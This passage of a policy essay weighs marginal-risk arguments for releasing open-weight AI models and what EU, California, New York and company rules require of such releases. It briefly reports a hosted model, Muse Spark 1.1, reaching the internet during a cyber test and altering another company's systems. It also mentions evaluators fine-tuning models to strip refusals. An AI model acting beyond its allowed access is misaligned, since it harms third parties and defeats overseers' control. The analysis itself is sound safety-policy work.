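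Something similar has happened to general ability. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (July 2025) scores 145.8, DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) 146.5, Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) 148.2, GLM-5.1 (April 2026) 149.9 and Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) 151.6. Each model scores less than two points above the one before, but the total gain is almost six points, about 70% of the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The uncertainty range around each score spans about ten points, so a developer could truthfully have described every step as within the margin of error. The index doesn't measure dangerous abilities, but it shows how quickly small steps can add up.

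Many people have noticed this problem, including some who favour open releases. Wallace and colleagues warned in the gpt-oss paper that a series of open-weight releases could push public models to high or critical levels without any clear jump, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues also say that small increases can add up to a large one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call OpenAI's comparison a moving target and object that OpenAI made it without outside oversight.

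The harshest criticism comes from *marginal risk is bs*, a post in the newsletter The Real AI. It points out that a developer can shrink the marginal risk of each release by taking smaller steps at the same pace. It also argues that if ten companies each add 1% to the risk every month, the total rises by about 10% a month. A commenter replied that risks from different developers overlap, so the total is less than their sum. Capabilities overlap too, so if the best public score is 50 and ten developers each publish a model that scores 53, the best score rises by 3 points, not 30. The small-steps problem arises only when each release builds on the last, as the four in the table do.

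The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) proposes solving this problem by setting a tolerable level of risk before measuring marginal risk. With a ceiling of 60, the regulator would stop the fourth release however little risk it added. If the regulator instead kept 50 as the permanent baseline and allowed an increase of 5 points in total, it would stop the second release. The ceiling is easier to defend because it is based on how much risk is tolerable, while the permanent baseline is based only on what happened to be public when the rule began.

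### When an equal model is already public

The best argument for marginal risk is also an objection to the ceiling. Suppose a developer outside the regulator's reach publishes a model that scores 64, and a company within its reach wants to publish an equally capable one. If the regulator refuses, an attacker will use the model already available. The refusal has little effect on misuse, but researchers and businesses lose a model they might have preferred.

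The marginal risk argument is stronger when the model already available is open-weight than when it is hosted. A company that hosts a badly protected model may later fix it, and then anyone who relaxed their own safeguards because of it will have made things worse. An open-weight model doesn't carry the same risk, because its developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

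Tse and colleagues accept the marginal-risk argument for models that only repeat what is already cheap and easy to get. Thinking Machines relied on it for Inkling when it said the release would not materially add to existing dangers. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research group GovAI, calls marginal risk a sensible approach in general and objects mainly to using competitors' models as the baseline. It reports that Anthropic and OpenAI justified such comparisons by arguing that stricter safeguards on one model do little if another company offers the same ability with weaker ones.

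Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, makes the case at the national level. Most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese. Hedlin argues that if the United States gave up on open weights, those models would spread anyway, and the country would lose its chance to develop safer ones and share the methods. Safer American models could well help ordinary users, but they would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because an attacker can download a more dangerous model instead.

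The same argument applies to the benefits of a release. If a new model adds little risk because people can already download an equally capable one, it also adds little for defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Their disagreement is about the value of having the first such model, so a developer releasing a second one can't claim that full value while counting only the risk it adds beyond the first.

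Marginal risk also depends on whether an equally capable model is already public or only expected. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will. Suppose two developers each have a model that scores 64, and no public model scores above 50. Each expects the other to publish, so it rates its own marginal risk as zero. When both publish, the best public score rises by 14 points, and neither accepts responsibility for the increase.

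Delaying a release can prevent harm even if someone else will soon publish an equal model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* that open-weight models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic. The estimate is very uncertain, and it assumes that otherwise no such open-weight models would exist and closed ones would have good safeguards. At that rate, if an equal model would follow six months after the first, publishing the first would cause about 50,000 deaths in expectation, while publishing the second would cause few or none. A developer therefore has a much weaker defence when an equal model is expected soon than when one is already available.

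### Ease of use

Two models with equal scores aren't necessarily equally useful to an attacker. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for misuse to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to match a competitor's. They wrote about safeguards in general, but the conditions also apply to publishing a second set of weights.

Attackers can only use an existing model if they know about it. Some who would never have found an obscure model may try a famous company's model with the same ability. This is more plausible for impulsive amateurs than for organised groups, who can read public benchmark results.

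Switching to the existing model would also have to be easy, so differences in size and price matter. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated networks would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 was more capable, but someone with $1,000 could make about 21 attempts with it and about 840 with the DeepSeek model. A new model with the same score as an old one can therefore add a good deal of risk if it is much cheaper or runs on ordinary hardware. Wallace and colleagues recognise that their comparison left out such differences, including how easy each model is to fine-tune and how often it hallucinates.

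The last condition is that using both models together gives an attacker no advantage. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. A better measure of what a release adds would be:

added capability = C(all public models and the new one) − C(all public models)

Here C is again the best score the assumed downloader could get. This figure can't be negative, since nobody has to use the new model. It can be positive even when the new model scores below its rival. If a rival solves 60 of 100 tasks and the new model solves 58, including 7 that the rival can't, the simple comparison gives −2 and the combined comparison gives +7. The gain of 7 assumes that the downloader can tell which answers are right.

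The same formula can account for price if the tester fixes the budget. At a budget of $1,000, a cheap model can raise C even though it would make no difference to someone with $1 million. So a release can help a novice a lot while adding nothing for a professional team.

These replies show that an equally capable model can add some risk, but they don't show that it is as dangerous as the first of its kind. If the two models are similar in size, price and strengths, and both are well known, the second release probably adds little deliberate misuse.

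### Precedent

Critics also worry about how one decision affects the next. Williams and colleagues argue that when companies measure themselves against competitors, the least responsible developer sets the standard for the industry. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also compare the situation to that of a worker exposed to asbestos in five companies' mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company can say that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure in its mine. Some courts would hold all five liable anyway, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they caused together.

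The asbestos comparison fits developers who publish similar models at about the same time. It fits less well when a company publishes an equally capable model a year later, since others had already made the ability available without its help. But the later company may still have influenced the first. If every developer knows it can publish freely once another has, all of them benefit when one goes first, and none has much reason to press the others to wait.

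Greenblatt is not persuaded by the argument for opposing open releases early, while the harm is still modest, to set a precedent that makes more dangerous ones easier to stop later. Greenblatt thinks this would require a major political fight for an uncertain and fairly small gain, and that supporters may not fully believe in what they are demanding. Despite the estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, Greenblatt suspects that open-weight models at that level would do more good than harm, because they help outside researchers work on the risk of AI systems escaping human control. That judgement would change for models that could greatly speed up AI research or the development of new biological weapons.

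This is a reasonable objection to campaigning against a release one thinks is beneficial. It is weaker against a rule that sets its ceiling in advance and allows an exception only when an equal model is already public. To get the exception, a developer would have to name the existing model, fine-tune both with the same effort, and show that its own was no cheaper or easier to misuse. The first developer to cross the ceiling could never qualify, because no equal model would be public yet.

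## What laws, company policies and evaluation practice require of open releases

Few developers publish enough evidence to claim such an exception. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that existing evaluation practice mostly suits closed models and leaves out risks that come with open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches, numbered PE1 to PE4, and use them to review how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. RAND, a US research organisation, published the results in May.

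### What the count can miss

"Most" means at least 19 families, so no more than 17 can have met some but not all of the four approaches. Even if the reviewers misjudged several families, the rate would still be low.

However, outside reviewers can count only what developers disclose. OpenAI, for example, never published the thresholds it said it had set before testing gpt-oss. Other developers may have run entire tests and kept the results private. A developer can still stop a bad release because of a private test, but the test can't reassure anyone outside the company.

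Documents can also make a test look better than it was. The Japan AI Safety Institute's first cyber evaluation of GLM-5.3 was faulty, but a reviewer checking only whether someone had run such an evaluation would have accepted it.

The count also gives every family equal weight. Skipping an expensive fine-tuning test may be reasonable for a small model far behind the best public ones, so the omission wasn't necessarily dangerous in all 36 families that fell short. The review period ended before the release of Inkling, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Thinking Machines tested Inkling before publishing it by fine-tuning it to comply with harmful requests, so practice may have improved a little since April.

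Other evidence suggests that disclosure is poor. In a comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, all of which release weights. Meta had a framework, but it didn't mention internal or external audits.

### The EU code

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Developers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues drafted its safety chapter. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies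 that don't sign must still obey the Act.

The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chapter's drafters wrote, in a statement collected in *AI Act Documents*, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it.

An open-weight model can be quite capable and still fall below this line. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model trained with less computing, but the presumption alone probably would not have covered gpt-oss-120b.

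Publishing a model's weights can reduce its developer's duties. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers of free, open-source models without systemic risk don't have to keep the documentation that the code sets out for other developers.

For models above the threshold, the code's clearest wording about release concerns safeguards. Signatories promise safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A developer that publishes weights therefore can't rely on refusals that a downloader can remove for a few thousand dollars. The code also lists release strategy as a possible source of systemic risk and suggests keeping the weights private at first as one way to stage access.

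Under the code, publishing the weights changes capability testing only indirectly. Signatories must match the elicitation that relevant misusers could achieve, and people who download the weights can fine-tune them. On this reading, signatories must already judge an open-weight model by the capabilities that can reasonably be elicited from it. But the same provision covers hosted models, and the code sets no lower capability threshold for open weights. The signatory also writes the misuse scenarios, so it could choose a misuser who knows a few jailbreaks but not how to fine-tune.

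The required safety margin partly makes up for this. Signatories have to set a margin that accounts for tests that miss some of a model's ability, improvements after the assessment, and disabled safeguards. All three matter more once the weights are public. Under the code, developers choose the size of the margin and have to justify it to the AI Office.

The code may require signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risk becomes unacceptable, but a recall is impossible once the weights are public. The code also requires them to act when a risk is likely to become unacceptable soon, and with open weights the time to do that is before publication. Because public weights can't be recalled, hurried testing is a bigger problem for open releases. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, while British and US government testers published their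 assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch.

A stricter standard for open weights could also have an odd effect on the code's security rules. Signatories must protect a model's unreleased weights from theft unless its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with public weights. The exemption makes sense as a judgement about marginal risk, since a thief gains little from a model weaker than one that is free to download.

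Suppose a company hosts a model that scores 55. The hypothetical open-weight model scores 48 as released, so the company has to guard its own model's weights. If the regulator instead uses the open-weight model's fine-tuned score of 57, the hosted model appears weaker and the company no longer has to guard its weights. But a thief who fine-tuned the hosted model might raise its score to 64. The regulator therefore has to apply the same elicitation to both models before deciding which is weaker.

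### California, New York and the federal government

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the most requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, assess models against them and review their safeguards before deployment.

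Publishing weights clearly counts as deployment under SB 53, because the law's definition includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. But the law does not specify whether a developer must fine-tune an open-weight model before judging it. A company could test only the model as released and still comply, provided that its published framework described this accurately and the company followed it. A small company would be exempt from the heaviest duties even if its model were very capable.

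SB 53 addresses marginal risk by excluding from its definition of catastrophic risk any risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from a public source other than an AI foundation model. A developer can therefore use a textbook as the baseline, but not a competitor's open-weight model. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't settle which baseline applies to a model that carries out a cyberattack itself.

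Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could modify a model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. That would have come close to requiring a fine-tuning test. The version agreed with the governor follows California's law much more closely and sets no separate capability standard for open weights.

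In August 2026, the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excluded open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a trade group for smaller technology companies against proposed restrictions on Chinese open models.

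MacCarthy uses Meta to show the problem with the exclusion. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because the testing company had misconfigured the environment, and then altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. The decision to publish gives no reason to think the new version would behave better, so it shouldn't excuse Meta from the same tests.

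If people will remove an open-weight model's safeguards, reviewers should test the model without them. The government will learn more from that test about an open release than about a hosted one. This is a better answer to the common objection that reviewing open-weight models is pointless because people will remove the safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove them from closed models too, which is true, but doing so is harder while a provider is watching.

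### OpenAI, Meta and Z.AI

OpenAI's policy is the most direct of the three. Its *Preparedness Framework* links fine-tuning a model during testing to a plan to release its weights, and OpenAI followed this policy for gpt-oss.

OpenAI doesn't set a lower threshold for open-weight models, but its safeguard requirements may have a similar effect. Before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches High, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. Under these rules, OpenAI probably couldn't publish the weights of a High model unless it used the framework's provision for adjusting requirements after a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards.

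The highest threshold in Meta's first framework, from February 2025, depended partly on how a model would be released. A model reached it if it could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk in the planned form of deployment. The same model could therefore be above the threshold as a download and below it as a hosted service. The word "uniquely" made the threshold harder to reach once an equally capable model was public, because later models would no longer be unique. Meta's current *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers such a wide range of actors that it doesn't settle how much fine-tuning a test should assume.

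Z.AI's joint framework with Concordia AI goes furthest, because it combines a fine-tuned score with a lower threshold. But Tse and colleagues published it in November 2026, after Z.AI had released GLM-5.3. It is also guidance for developers in general, so how much it matters in practice will depend on whether Z.AI applies it to its next model.

### Who answers for a derivative

An open-weight model may pass through several teams, often in different countries, before anyone misuses it. Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to determine who is accountable for harm. Suppose the developer of the invented model publishes it with a score of 48 and estimates that its assumed downloader could reach 57. A security company then fine-tunes the model on real software flaws and publishes a copy that scores 62, which is above the threshold of 60.

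Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company can't find out that figure, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold, or a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk. The Commission acknowledged that, at the time, few modifications would meet this test.

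Suppose the invented model took exactly 10²⁵ operations to train. At the chip speed assumed for gpt-oss, that is about 7 million H100-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. The security company would become a provider if it used more than about 2.3 million hours, or $4.7 million of computing. It used 5,000 hours, or $10,000. The table compares this with other modifications of the same model, including one as large as Anthropic's removal of GLM-5.3's refusals.

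| Modification | Chip-hours | Share of original computing | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals, on the scale of Anthropic's work | 2,200 | 0.03% | No |
| The security company's fine-tuning | 5,000 | 0.07% | No |
| A professional team spending $1 million | 500,000 | 7% | No |
| A company spending $5 million | 2.5 million | 36% | Yes |

Even the team with $1 million, plausibly the strongest group likely to publish its work, stays far below the threshold. The test measures how much training effort someone has added relative to the original training. This is a sensible way to decide who should document a model's training, but it is a weak measure of danger.

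The security company therefore doesn't have a model provider's duties under the AI Act for the copy that scores 62. It may have other duties if it sells the copy as part of a finished product, and criminal law still applies if it knowingly helps an attacker. The original developer remains responsible for the model it published. If it signed the code, it must also watch for new risks after release, for example by monitoring software repositories and public forums. The developer may find the security company's copy that way, but it can't withdraw the copy. If the security company had spent $5 million, both companies would be providers, each responsible for its own model.

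California's law leaves a similar gap. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that a company itself has used or plans to use, so someone who spends $10,000 on a model trained by another company isn't covered.

It would be fairer to divide responsibility by what each party could foresee. The original developer would be responsible for anything that the downloader it assumed could do within the stated budget and period, no matter who did the work. If $10,000 was enough to reach 62 soon after release, the developer's estimate of 57 was badly wrong, and a regulator should ask how carefully the developer tested. The modifier would be responsible for any dangerous ability it knowingly added, so both could be responsible for the same derivative.

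A duty to test every derivative would be impractical because few of the more than 1,000 producers that 10a Labs counted could afford a serious biology or cyber evaluation. A narrower duty could cover people who train an already capable model on working exploits or hazardous biology. That would include the security company, which has the expertise to test its own copy, but not someone who fine-tunes a model to write better Portuguese.

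The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails under test* raises the possibility that regulators could also extend obligations along the supply chain to inference providers, which run models on their own servers for customers. This would work best for very large models, since few people have the hardware to run them privately, but it wouldn't stop a group with its own chips.

### A red line across borders

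An international red line is a level of danger that governments agree not to let AI developers cross. Suppose the original developer is in one country and the security company is in another. If the agreement covers only the demonstrated capability of a model as released, the first government can say that its developer published a model scoring 48. If the agreement also uses the EU's computing test, the second government can say that its company used too little computing power to count as a provider. Neither government would have broken the agreement, even though anyone could download a model that scores 62.

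To close this gap, the agreement would have to hold the first government responsible for what a downloader anywhere in the world could get from the weights, because that government has the last chance to keep them private. The parties would need to agree in advance on the budget, skill and time horizon to assume for that downloader. Otherwise each government would be tempted to assume a weak downloader for its own companies and a strong one for everyone else's.

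The second government would also need duties, based on what a derivative can do rather than how much computing went into it. Although that government can't undo the original release, it can stop a company in its territory from publishing a more dangerous copy. Responsibility should depend partly on timing. If the derivative uses a training method invented four years after release, and the agreed horizon was two years, it would be unreasonable to say the first government broke its promise.

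Tse and colleagues observe that international discussions have often called for risk thresholds but have not produced any specific to open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* does, however, describe managing these models as an area of mutual interest, because they cross borders and no single developer can control them.

Public weights make an agreement between governments easier to verify. Any government can download the model, fine-tune it and check another government's estimate of its capabilities, which it can't do with a hosted model unless the provider cooperates. But a check after publication can only show that a model already released exceeds the agreed limit. To prevent such a release, governments would have to let one another's testers work with the weights beforehand, and a developer might fear that a foreign government would copy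 them.

Enforcement after release would be partly effective. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a US ban on published weights would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, since bad actors abroad would download them anyway. MacCarthy replies that bad actors wouldn't necessarily find this easy, because they would need to download the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a cloud company's servers, and a US ban can reach both. This argument is good for people with few resources and for models too large for a private computer. It is less convincing for a foreign state or a well-funded criminal group, which can get the weights from another source and run them elsewhere.

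MacCarthy accepts that the real difficulty is companies and computers outside US jurisdiction, and recommends cooperation with China. He argues that the United States would have more to bargain with if it required both open and closed models to comply with safety rules before entering its market. The EU already imposes duties on developers who enter its market, wherever they are based. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, a company that builds the model into a product sold there takes on the provider's duties. That gives the EU someone to hold responsible for the product, but not for an attack on Europe by someone who runs the same weights abroad.
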